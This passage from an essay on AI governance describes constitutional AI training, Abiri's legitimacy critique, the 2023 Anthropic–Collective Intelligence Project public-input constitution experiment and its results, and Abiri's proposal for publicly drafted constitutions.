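An AI constitution is a written set of principles that a developer uses to train a model. In Anthropic's original version of constitutional AI, published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles. Further training then favours answers that an AI judge rates as more consistent with them. Written principles are easier to inspect than principles that are only implicit in thousands of human ratings.

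Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that this only partly solves the problem of legitimacy. People can read the general principles but often cannot learn why the model gave a particular answer, which Abiri calls the opacity deficit. The principles also come from a private company rather than a political community that debated them, which Abiri calls the political community deficit.

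#### The 2023 experiment

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution. The participants were broadly representative of US adults by age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

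The voters fell into two groups with somewhat different opinions, though the groups agreed on most statements. The researchers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, kept those with enough support in both groups, and reworded them as principles for training. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own in its concepts and values. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

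Anthropic then trained one small model on the public constitution and another on the company's own constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age, disability and race. These results suggest that developers can use public input in training without making a model less capable.

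The experiment was weaker as an exercise in self-government. Anthropic chose the participants, the method and the standard for agreement, and it had no duty to adopt the result. Participants could reject individual statements but not the model itself. Statements that divided the groups also dropped out, such as those on whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, though legislatures often have to decide such questions.

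In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respecting disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, drawing on public input from the experiment. This counts against a strict reading of premise 4, because a developer can revise a constitution each time it trains a new model. But Anthropic still decided which principle to adopt.

#### Abiri's proposal

Abiri proposes that citizens help draft a constitution through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers would have to use it in training every frontier model that operates in the jurisdiction, whether a company or a government deploys it. In later work, Abiri adds that the institution adopting the constitution should have to respond to the public's proposals and justify any departure from them. People could also amend the constitution through public procedures, and auditors could check a model against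 it.

The proposal could meet premise 2 better than the 2023 experiment did, because a legislature could refuse to admit a model that did not comply. It could also work for models already in use if the law required their successors to follow the new constitution. But the country would need enough influence over developers. If a small country depended on a foreign model, the developer might prefer to withdraw, and citizens would then have to choose between the developer's rules and no model.

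Abiri presents the idea as a thought experiment and assumes that constitutional training works as developers claim. If a model does not reliably follow its constitution, writing the constitution does not give the public control over the model's behaviour. Separate national constitutions could also conflict. Abiri suggests that national or municipal bodies write the basic rules for models with global reach and that other places add local rules, but it is unclear who would decide when local rules conflict with the basic ones.

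A public constitution would also be too general to settle the benefits claimant's case. It might require models to treat people fairly and acknowledge uncertainty, but it probably wouldn't mention airport records, so the country would still need a more specific rule about travel data.
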